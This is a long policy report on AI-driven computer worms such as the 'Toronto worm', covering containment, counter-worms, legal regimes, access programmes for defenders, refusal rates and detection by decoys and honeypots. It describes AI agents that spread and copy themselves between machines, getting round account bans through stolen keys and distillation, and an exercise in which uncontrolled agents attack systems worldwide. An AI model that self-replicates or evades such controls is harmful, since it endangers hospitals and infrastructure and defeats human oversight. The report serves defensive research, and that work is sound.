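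Cutting infected machines off from each other may not stop an AI-driven worm. A Sality machine that lost contact with the others could no longer receive orders, so the operator could no longer use it. But a copy of the Toronto worm with its own GPU needs no orders, and it could keep attacking any machine it could reach after losing contact with the other copies. Cutting contact might work better against infected cameras and other weak devices, which depend on a GPU machine elsewhere.

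The measures most likely to work are therefore disconnecting infected networks, isolating GPU machines, changing stolen passwords and patching. Network segmentation would also help a lot if organisations had set it up beforehand. None of these measures depends on finding a central server to shut down, but thousands of owners have to carry them out, and some will never hear about the outbreak.

A slow worm gives them more time, though perhaps less than it seems. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to double its infections every few days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about 25 in two weeks and, if enough vulnerable devices existed, more than 10 million in ten weeks, which is roughly how long it took to set up the Conficker mailing list. The clean-up at ten weeks would be hundreds of thousands of times larger than at two.

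### Should defenders release a worm of their own?

Since many owners will not act, some people have suggested sending out software that acts for them. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded to the Toronto paper in issue 467 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, suggesting that people may need to release AI agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against hostile ones.

In August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm appeared, someone released a second worm, Welchia, that entered computers through the same Windows flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004. But Welchia generated so much traffic searching for new machines that it overloaded networks. It disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and Air Canada's check-in systems, and for several hours it shut down the State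 Department's system for checking visa applicants.

Releasing a counter-worm would also be a crime in most countries, because it enters computers without the owners' permission. A warrant could protect government agents in their own country, but the US Constitution requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched. That would be hard to do for a program that chooses its targets as it spreads. The program could also easily spread to another country, where the warrant would have no legal force and the government might treat the intrusion as an attack.

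Supporters of counter-worms reply that the law protects the wrong people. Rodney Joffe of Neustar, who came to lead the Conficker group, complained in 2009 that a Canadian law against running programs on other people's computers without permission had stopped scientists and governments from releasing the equivalent of vaccines. An owner who leaves an infected machine online also harms other people, who therefore have some claim to interfere. A modern counter-worm could search for machines more slowly than Welchia did, avoid hospitals and expire after a few days.

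These replies address part of the legal objection but not the practical one. Welchia had to install one patch, but a counter-worm against the Toronto worm would also have to change people's passwords and settings. A mistake could lock a doctor out of patient records, and language models still make plenty of mistakes, as the Toronto worm's many failed attempts showed.

A counter-worm would also start late. If it were released a week after the first worm and both doubled every three days, the counter-worm would have about a fifth as many copies until one of them ran short of targets. Security teams would have to deal with both worms and might not be able to tell them apart.

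Defensive agents look much more promising on networks whose owners have agreed to them. A hospital could let an agent search its machines, isolate infected ones and ask a person before touching anything that patients depend on. This avoids most of the legal problems, and the agent never has to spread by itself. For networks whose owners haven't agreed, Germany's approach of having a public agency send a tested command through internet providers seems safer than a counter-worm.

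### Who would be in charge in the first 48 hours?

All three of the countries below divide the work between a technical agency and the police.

| | Technical help for victims | Criminal investigation | Overall coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CISA | FBI | A temporary group of agencies, under National Security Council policy |
| United Kingdom | NCSC | National Crime Agency | Ministers and officials in COBR, the government's crisis committee |
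| Canada | Cyber Centre | Royal Canadian Mounted Police | Public Safety Canada; the Treasury Board takes a leading role for government networks |

The American arrangement comes from a 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, which also makes the Office of the Director of National Intelligence responsible for supplying intelligence. That office now has a larger role through the Super Intelligence Force, and it is unclear who would have the final say if the task force and CISA disagreed. After its staff cuts, CISA could help fewer victims at once than the directive's drafters probably expected.

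The British arrangement is simpler. The NCSC coordinates the technical response, and ministers make the largest decisions. In Canada, the law limits what CSE, the most capable agency, can do at home. CSE can run operations against foreign computers to defend important Canadian systems, but it may not direct them at infrastructure inside Canada. It can work on a private company's network only if the owner asks in writing and the minister has authorised it. These limits protect Canadians from their own intelligence service, but they could delay help if hundreds of companies needed it on the same weekend.

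None of these bodies can give orders abroad. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on computer crime, requires its members to keep a contact point open around the clock, mostly to preserve evidence and help with investigations. It does not let one country clean another's machines. The PlugX operation got around this because ten countries arranged legal permission for clean-ups on their territory. Those clean-ups sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*. Making such agreements in advance would save a lot of time, although many infected machines would probably be in countries that had not signed up.

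Governments rehearse for large cyberattacks. The United States has run the Cyber Storm exercise roughly every two years since 2006, and Britain and Canada have taken part. The published exercise closest to an AI-driven worm came from RAND, an American research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior US officials facing a massive cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

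That is a more extreme case than a criminal's worm, and two-hour discussions cannot test whether anyone could disconnect a power company. But participants wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and they indicated that the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out.

They also chose incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. In a real outbreak, officials may well still not know who is responsible after 48 hours. Governments could agree beforehand to isolate infected GPU machines and warn other countries, since both steps make sense whoever released the worm. They could wait for better evidence before making decisions about retaliation.

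## What can AI developers and device makers do?

AI developers can keep their strongest models away from attackers and give defenders early access, but only while they control those models. Makers of software and connected devices can fix the flaws a worm uses, and European law is starting to require them to. Neither group can do much about models people have already downloaded or old devices that no longer get updates.

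### Early access for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to publicly release Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was better than almost any human expert at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead it gave access to organisations that build widely used software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access.

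One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

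OpenAI gave access to more people from the start. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's approach in April as relying more on checking who users are than on restricting what the models can do. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September. Applicants have to verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal promises about how they will use the models.

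Anthropic and OpenAI each now offer different levels of access. The table shows how their models responded to requests for offensive work, such as building an exploit. The companies used different tests, so the two columns can't be compared. Anthropic's results come from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) and OpenAI's from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

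| Who is asking | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Safeguards blocked all 50 tasks | Completed 1.5% of requests |
| Users approved for defensive work | Safeguards blocked 46 of 50 | Completed 2.0% |
| Users approved for simulated attacks | Safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 | A specially trained version completed 95.0% |

Approval at the middle level makes little difference for offensive work. A hospital's security team at that level can ask the model to analyse malicious software or review code, but probably can't ask it to attack the hospital's own network to see how far a worm would get. That requires the highest level, and a stolen account with that access would be just as useful to a criminal. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key, which makes accounts harder to steal.

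### How many flaws have these programmes fixed?

The programmes have found far more flaws than anyone has publicly fixed. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July 2026, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software (whose code anyone can read and reuse). More than 33,000 of them were serious. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check these figures, because publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers.

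OpenAI's results are less complete but suggest the same conclusion. Its researchers used the specially trained version of GPT-5.6 to find more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system. Each flaw could give an attacker more control of a machine.

The best public evidence on repairs comes from Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who examined Anthropic's public list of findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the list had 7,349 entries in early November. After Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, 5,276 were left. Anthropic had marked 217 of those, about 4%, as fixed. Since September, it had added 4,613 entries and marked only 15 more as fixed.

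The figure of 217 is too low for the whole programme, because it seems to leave out repairs that partners made to their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Companies that used a separate Anthropic tool to scan their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

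These companies have paid staff, while volunteers maintain much open-source software. Some volunteers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch.

False alarms add to the volunteers' work. By May, reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the model's most serious findings and confirmed 90.6% as real flaws. But by October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand, so it sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them in bulk.

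Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the first 34 he analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. His project may be unusual because people have been searching its code for flaws for decades.

A patch also has to reach users before attackers start using the flaw. *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) describes one case where this failed. Researchers used Mythos to find a critical flaw in a file-sharing program, and attackers later exploited it. Such cases seem rare so far, since Garrity found known attacks on only two of 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. Owners may have patched in time, or attackers may have had easier options.

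These programmes could protect against worms mainly by removing flaws that a future exploit like EternalBlue would use. They would have done much less against the Toronto worm, which used no undiscovered flaws.

### Who doesn't get access?

Many smaller organisations that could benefit from these models don't have access to them, or don't have the staff to use them. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had only about 200 members at the time.

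In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for some poorer organisations, starting with American water systems, electricity operators, local governments and small banks (OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026)). The training may matter more than the access, because a water company with one IT worker could easily end up with a long list of flaws and nobody to fix them.

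Nationality has also been a barrier. In spring 2026 no European government had access to Mythos, according to The Next Web, although the UK's AI Security Institute had tested it. The White House had spent several weeks blocking Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more organisations access. A commentator writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, blamed Europe's exclusion on both Anthropic's fear of European fines and Washington's declining trust in its allies.

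IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered its own model to the European Commission. In June, Anthropic was about to make ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the first EU body with access to Mythos (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

Organisations that do get access can lose it suddenly. The US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly because it was concerned about foreign nationals using them. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 at the end of June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A hospital that depended on one of these models to monitor its network would have needed a replacement immediately.

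### Refusals, bans and resold access

Models on companies' own servers have become much better at refusing to help attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which people or programs tried to trick models into helping with cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That still leaves 8.5%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give an attacker a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). In practice, attempts are not independent, and the developer can close an account that makes a suspicious series of requests, so monitoring accounts matters as well as training the model.

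Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber ability. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first it limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. So a company's own safety rules can slow it down, at least sometimes. But OpenAI both wrote the rules and decided when Astra met them.

AI companies also publish reports on the misuse they catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and other operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic shared information with authorities and other companies when it thought this was appropriate. Such reports help because someone banned by one company can open an account with another. But the reports can't show how much misuse went unnoticed.

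Almost none of the cases involved Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. The exception, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, was a large covert campaign to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. If the copier published the new model, Anthropic's safeguards would no longer apply.

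Resellers offer a simpler way around account bans. They steal customers' access keys, the secret codes that programs use to connect to a model, or open accounts under false names, then sell the access to people who could not get it themselves. When a key is stolen, the misuse appears under the legitimate customer's account, so the AI company may ban the victim.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen keys to sell access to its AI services. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Lawsuits like this work against resellers who depend on one website, but stolen keys are easy to replace. Companies could also limit what a new key can do, or check the customer again when the key's use suddenly changes.

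### What the law requires of AI developers

Three laws set the main duties for developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are similar because New York agreed to bring its law closer to California's. The EU's AI Act covers more models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
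| Main duties | Large developers publish a safety plan and follow it | Much the same | Test the model, reduce serious risks and secure the model against theft |
| Which developers | Stricter duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Above $500 million in yearly revenue | Those whose models pose a "systemic risk" |
| When to report a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
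| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The American laws would not cover most AI-run attacks. Under SB 53, a developer must plan for a cyberattack that its model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if the attack could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers mostly have to report incidents only after harm on that scale has happened, or after someone has died or been hurt because a developer lost control of a model. A break-in that cost a hospital $5 million would fall far below the damage threshold, which even WannaCry might only just have met.

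The EU's rules on cyberattacks are more demanding. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements, and it lists cyberattacks as one of four risks they must always assess. Signatories agree to send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious security breach, or within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

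None of the three laws would clearly have closed the reporting gap in Australia's Medicare case, because they require developers to report to regulators, not to the owner of the affected system.

The laws also don't require developers to get government approval before releasing a model. The US government has intervened anyway, without a settled procedure. It suspended Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at first. Some critics object to leaving such choices to the companies. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the companies are making value judgments for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

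### Why these laws don't reach someone running an open-weight model

These duties fall on the developer, not on a person who downloads a model and runs it at home. That person would still break the law by hacking, but has no duty to keep the safeguards, monitor what the model does or report an incident. A regulator could fine the publisher for releasing a dangerous model without proper testing, but the fine would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

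A model small enough for a worm may not be covered at all. SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and the EU normally presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵. A common way to estimate the number is to multiply six by the model's parameters and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. For a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, about what Alibaba used for its Qwen 3 models, this gives:

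6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴

That is about a fifteenth of California's threshold and two-thirds of the EU's. The European Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, but only after it recognises the danger. These thresholds made more sense when only very large models could do serious damage, but the Toronto worm's model ran on a single GPU.

### Should governments limit the strongest open-weight models?

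Supporters of limits on open-weight models want developers to test the models before release, and to delay or withhold the most dangerous ones. They argue mainly that a release can't be undone. Delay would also give software makers time to find and patch flaws, though many of the forecasters Halstead and Righetti surveyed thought a four-month head start was too short.

If they are right, attacks should increase in the months after a much stronger open-weight model comes out, especially against products whose users patch slowly. Some evidence supports this. The UK's NCSC said in November that attackers were already using cheap open-weight models. In Palisade's tests, the newer Qwen model copied itself to another machine far more often than an older one. So better open-weight models probably make worms more practical, even though older ones are already available.

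Opponents say that limits would hurt defenders more than attackers. A criminal can buy resold access, trick a company's model or download a model from a country without limits. A small security firm that follows the rules may get only refusals. By August, defenders using several companies' models had been complaining about frequent refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). An open-weight model also lets a hospital keep patient data on its own computers, and no foreign government can switch it off.

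The Toronto team leans towards open models, even though its results could be used to argue against them. Papernot told the University of Toronto that solutions would involve more open-source AI models of all sizes and transparency from the companies that make the most powerful ones. Researchers who want to build defences against a worm like his need a model they can run on an isolated network and study in detail. Guan and colleagues also want rigorous, transparent testing of both open-weight and closed models. These aims are compatible because a developer can test a model thoroughly before publishing it.

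Opponents predict that attackers will carry on with little interruption if governments restrict open-weight models. The NCSC's findings also partly support this view, because some attackers were using resold access to commercial models. But the agency did not publish how many attackers used each kind of model. If agencies released those figures, along with how much attackers achieved with each kind, we could much more easily tell which side is right.

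The best evidence that powerful models help defenders is Mozilla's 271 repairs and the other large results, which came from closed models whose developers chose who could use them. These results don't show that everyone needs to be able to download such models.

Both sides' arguments depend partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. If the UK AI Security Institute's estimated lag of 6 to 10 months applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between October 2026 and February 2027. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. On either estimate, the head start that Glasswing gave defenders may be nearly over.

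The short lag is a reason to act quickly, but it also limits what one government can achieve. Several of the strongest open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and the Qwen models, come from Chinese companies. An American ban on publishing such models would not bind those companies, and Americans could probably still download the files. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them, because it did not find enough evidence of extra risk. That evidence is now much stronger, but US restrictions still would not bind foreign developers.

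Developers could also try to publish models that lack dangerous skills. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed material related to biological weapons from a model's training data, and the model then resisted considerable efforts to teach it the subject. This would be harder for hacking, because finding flaws to exploit takes much the same knowledge of code as finding flaws to repair. Removing that knowledge would also make the model a poor programming assistant.

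Requiring tests before release seems worthwhile even if other countries don't join in. Testing costs little compared with training, and a bad result would at least warn defenders. A developer could then give software makers the model a few months early, as Anthropic did. The case for banning the strongest open-weight models is much weaker unless China takes part. Any testing rule should also cover small models and require testing them with the kind of software that made the Toronto worm effective.

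### Rules for software and connected devices

If products still have easy flaws to attack, limiting AI models only slows attackers down. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts more of the responsibility for those flaws on the companies that sell the products. It covers most software and devices that connect to a network, from phone apps to baby monitors, wherever the maker is based. Some products with their own safety laws, such as cars and medical devices, are exempt.

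The first major duty began on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, more details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do about it. These rules also apply to products sold before the law took effect.

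Early warnings from device makers could be very useful against a worm. If the makers of a camera, a router and a printer all reported attacks on the same day, the authorities might recognise one worm using several flaws. But a maker can only report attacks it knows about, and the maker of a cheap camera may have no way to tell that someone has hijacked the device.

The other main duties start on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to ensure products are sold without known exploitable flaws, use secure default settings and provide free security updates. The updates must normally continue for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Authorities will be able to order a company to fix, withdraw or recall a product, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

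The UK's law, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, is narrower. Since April 2024, makers of connected consumer products have had to do three things:

- avoid default passwords that are the same on every device or easy to guess
- publish a way for people to report security flaws
- state how long the product will receive security updates.

The password rule would have blocked one of the ways the Toronto worm got into machines. The update rule is weaker because a maker can comply by promising updates for only a very short time. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Most laptops and desktop computers are exempt, as are products made only for businesses.

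The United States has no comparable federal law for consumer devices. American buyers will benefit from the European rules if makers sell the same version everywhere, which is often cheaper than maintaining two.

None of these laws requires owners to install updates, use a different password for each service or configure a database properly. The laws also exempt, or put lighter duties on, volunteers who write open-source software without selling it. That seems fair, given how overloaded the volunteers already are, but companies build many products on their code. Under the EU law, a company that sells such a product is responsible for its flaws, which gives the company a reason to help the volunteers fix them.

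### Who would have to fix an old TV box?

Suppose a family in Germany bought a €50 Android TV box from an online shop in 2023 and connected it to their Wi-Fi. Its maker, a small company in China, released the last update in 2024. In December 2026 a worm hijacks the box through a flaw that has been public for a year. The family doesn't notice, because the box still plays films.

The maker doesn't have to repair the box, because the Cyber Resilience Act requires updates only for boxes that enter the EU market from December 2027. If the maker learned of the attack, the Act would still require it to report the flaw and warn users. The authorities would also struggle to fine a company with no office or assets in Europe.

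The shop has a clearer duty. Since 2022, EU consumer law has required sellers to make sure that buyers of connected products get security updates for as long as they can reasonably expect them. The law doesn't set a number of years for a TV box. If a court decided that the family could expect four years, the shop would have to get the box repaired, replace it or eventually refund the money. A replacement or refund is more likely, because the shop can't write the update itself. But the family would have to know about the problem and complain, and one refund would still leave thousands of other boxes without updates.

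An authority probably could not order a recall of this box either. The EU's general product safety law allows recalls of products that endanger consumers. A box that works normally for its owner while attacking a hospital doesn't fit that law well. The answer changes with the date of sale:

| Box sold in | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The shop may owe updates, a replacement or a refund, but a recall is unlikely | The 2022 Act does not apply |
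| Early 2026 | An EU law on radio equipment requires protection against harming networks, and authorities can order the maker or importer to fix or recall the box | The maker must avoid shared default passwords and state how long updates will last, and authorities can order a recall if it doesn't |
| 2028 | The maker must normally provide five years of updates, and authorities can order a repair or recall | Same as 2026, unless the law changes |

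The EU's new rules apply to each device based on when that unit enters the market, not when the company designed the model. A company still shipping its 2025 model in 2028 will have to meet them.

Even a lawful recall may not get many TV boxes back. Few people register a cheap TV box, so the seller may not know who still has one, and owners have little reason to return a box that works. Before a worm appears, shops could offer a discount on a new box to anyone who hands in an unsupported one. During an outbreak, the owner's internet provider could restrict the box's connection, even if the maker had gone out of business.

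The weakest point for future boxes is the sale by post from a foreign company that European authorities can't reach. Authorities can usually find the online marketplace that took the order, even when they can find neither the maker nor the importer. Making the marketplace pay for the recall would give it a good reason to stop listing boxes that nobody intends to update.

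## What does research on countermeasures need to produce?

Guan and colleagues propose three defences against worms like theirs: detecting the worm, reducing the weaknesses it can exploit, and limiting how far it can spread from an infected machine. Researchers have had some success with the first two against other AI-run attacks. But most of their experiments set one AI agent against one website, so nobody knows how much these defences would slow a worm. Finding out will require tests on realistic networks, which are expensive and need careful containment.

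### Recognising an AI agent by what it does

Antivirus programs have traditionally looked for signatures, such as fragments of code from earlier attacks. An AI-driven worm can write different commands for each machine, so signatures are less effective at detecting it. Researchers working on detection therefore look more at behaviour, such as the order in which a program acts and how it reacts when something fails.

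The Toronto worm would have been fairly easy to catch this way. It communicated through unusual network ports, added its own login keys to machines it took over, and tried stolen passwords across the network. But Guan and colleagues left out features that would help it hide, and they warn that these signs are specific to their prototype.

An agent's patterns of behavior may remain useful for detecting attacks longer than its specific commands do. In *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), an agent running on a small language model used different commands from one run to the next, but it also got stuck in loops and repeated similar commands. The paper concludes that watching chains of actions is more promising than looking for fixed signatures. Better models will probably get stuck less often, so a detector should not depend on these mistakes alone.

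It is also hard to tell an agent from ordinary automation. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives the example of a program that repeatedly contacts an online service and then runs commands. The program is an AI agent if the service is a language model, but a harmless script if the service is a catalogue of software updates. A detector that relies only on this behaviour cannot distinguish them, so it either misses the agent or flags the script.

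Real agents and scripts usually differ a little. For example, a language model's answer arrives in small pieces, and an agent tends to run its next command just after the answer ends. The paper leaves testing a detector built on such details to later work. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) doubted that timing would be reliable, because attackers can disguise it.

Detectors need a very low rate of false alarms to be useful. If a company runs 100,000 automated jobs a day and a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff will get 100 false alarms every day and will probably be ignoring them by the time a worm arrives. Researchers therefore need to test detectors on networks full of ordinary automation, and to report the false alarms and the time to the first correct alarm as well as the share of attacks caught.

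*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a small two-week exercise in which AI agents attacked a copy of AISI's own research platform. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' access rights. So existing products can detect some agents, but an organisation with the wrong product might detect none.

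### Identifying the model behind an attack

Other researchers try to identify which AI model an attacker is using. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built fake services that give an agent something useful only after it completes a task that can reveal its model. For example, a service might withhold access keys until the visitor writes a short note explaining a change to the system. Models word and organise such notes differently, so defenders can compare the note with samples from known models.

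Pasquini and colleagues also tried to identify the software that connects the model to tools and runs its commands. For instance, a service can delay its reply to see how long the software waits before giving up. They identified the right model out of 15 in 90–92% of cases on two of their traps, and the right software out of four in 92% of cases. When they told six models to give a false name, the models' writing still helped identify them.

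The accuracy figures from these tests apply only when the agent finds the trap and cooperates with it, and the defender chooses from a list of known models. The tests did not measure whether defenders can pick agents out of a company's everyday traffic.

Identifying the model behind an attack could be useful against a worm, because copies of a Toronto-type worm normally carry the same model, even though they may use different attacks on different machines. If traps in several hospitals recorded the same model and the same surrounding software in one week, investigators would have a reason to look for a single outbreak. The match would be weak evidence on its own, because many unrelated attackers use the same popular models.

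Comparing hospitals requires someone to collect the records. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose an international exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others would share signs of attacks by AI agents. They argue that attackers already spread their work over several models and platforms, so one company sees only part of an attack. For a worm running on a downloaded model, the exchange would have to rely on victims and network operators for these signs.

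### Decoys

A honeypot is a fake computer or service set up to attract attackers. Legitimate users have little reason to touch it, so a visit is a much clearer warning than unusual behaviour on a real machine. Honeypots can also waste an AI agent's time, because the agent decides what to do next based on what it finds.

In an early test in *Perry* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as the attacker. It stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of the ten trials with each of three decoy strategies. This is weak evidence that the decoys prevented theft, because an attacker with a 20% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The share of the agent's commands that went to decoys, about 90%, is more informative.

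Newer models are harder to distract. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six common kinds of fixed decoy on six models and found that, on average, the decoys affected fewer than a fifth of an agent's first 20 steps. The agents noticed inconsistencies and went back to the real target.

Wang and colleagues therefore built decoys that grow as the agent explores. If the agent opens a fake settings file, a small language model fills the file with believable details, such as the address of a database that doesn't exist. If the agent then looks for the database, the system creates that too. A separate program records everything the system has invented, so that the fake world stays consistent.

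The tests paired four attacking models with 15 web applications, for 60 combinations. The attackers had three tries at each and never compromised a real target. The decoys absorbed about half of the agents' actions, and about 90% of the agents' claims to have finished relied on fake evidence. However, the real weakness stayed open throughout, so the protection would end if an agent stopped pursuing the decoys.

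Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, dealt with this problem by moving the attacker away from the real application. Their defence has three steps:

1. Before any attack, an AI model reads the application's source code, predicts where attackers will probe, and plans fake pages and passwords.
2. A program called a router watches each visitor. If the visitor opens a fake page, uses a planted password or attacks one of the predicted places, the router marks the visitor as an attacker.
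3. The router sends all of the attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application with fake data. A working exploit then takes over only the copy.

They tried this against Claude Opus 4.8 and against ARTEX, the attack tool that the FBI warned about in November.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, with defence |
|---|---|---|
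| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used to design the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

These are the strongest published results for decoys against AI agents. Nine of the 40 ARTEX tasks had no valid run with the defence, so the first zero covers 31 runs. Across both sets, 30 valid runs were on tasks where ARTEX had succeeded without the defence, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 12%.

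ARTEX still often found a working exploit, taking over the isolated copy in 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router usually recognised ARTEX quickly, after a median of six requests and 27 seconds on the first set of tasks. Planning the decoys cost only about $2 per application.

A more elaborate version, in which an AI model added decoys during the attack, did not do clearly better. This fits with Wang and colleagues' results better than it might seem, because their decoys have to keep an agent occupied for the whole attack, while Roh and colleagues' decoys only have to expose it once.

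Roh and colleagues did not compare their defence with blocking a visitor once the router had marked it as an attacker, which would be simpler and might work about as well. They also did not measure how much results vary between repeated runs. Their check for false alarms was easy, because the program they used followed links like an ordinary visitor but didn't log in, search or upload anything. The router never marked it as an attacker in 117 runs.

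The router also has to recognise when requests come from the same attacker, and an attacker that returns under a new identity starts with no history. Each machine that a worm infects gives it a new address to attack from, so the router would have to catch every copy separately, before any of them got an exploit through.

Planted fake passwords might work unusually well against a worm. The Toronto worm's copies shared the passwords they found. If one copy picked up a fake password, others might try it too, and each attempt would point defenders to another infected machine. Nobody has published a test of this idea.

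Attackers will adapt to decoys too. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on honeypots and language models, describes a long contest between people who build decoys and people who try to recognise them. Pasquini and colleagues note that AI agents can get much better at recognising common decoys when told what to look for. Tests should therefore include attackers that expect decoys.

### Finding weaknesses before the worm does

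The second line of research aims to reduce the attack surface, the set of weaknesses an attacker can reach. Guan and colleagues suggest using AI agents to test an organisation's own network, and adapting their prototype to find and repair weaknesses instead of spreading.

In AISI's exercise, one model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Model use cost less than £150 for this finding and less than £1,000 for the whole project.

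Staff time was the larger problem. When the models only read the source code, they produced the most reports of serious flaws, but experienced engineers found that many were minor or impossible to exploit. Reports were more conclusive when an agent or a security researcher had to carry out the attack on the running system. A good tool should therefore prove that a weakness is real before an engineer reviews it.

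Guan and colleagues also want tools that forecast how long a patch will take, which managers now mostly have to guess. If a hospital expects a patch in ten days and a worm is spreading through similar hospitals in three days, it should probably disconnect the vulnerable system now. If the patch will be ready tomorrow, waiting may do less harm.

### Repairing flaws and checking the repairs

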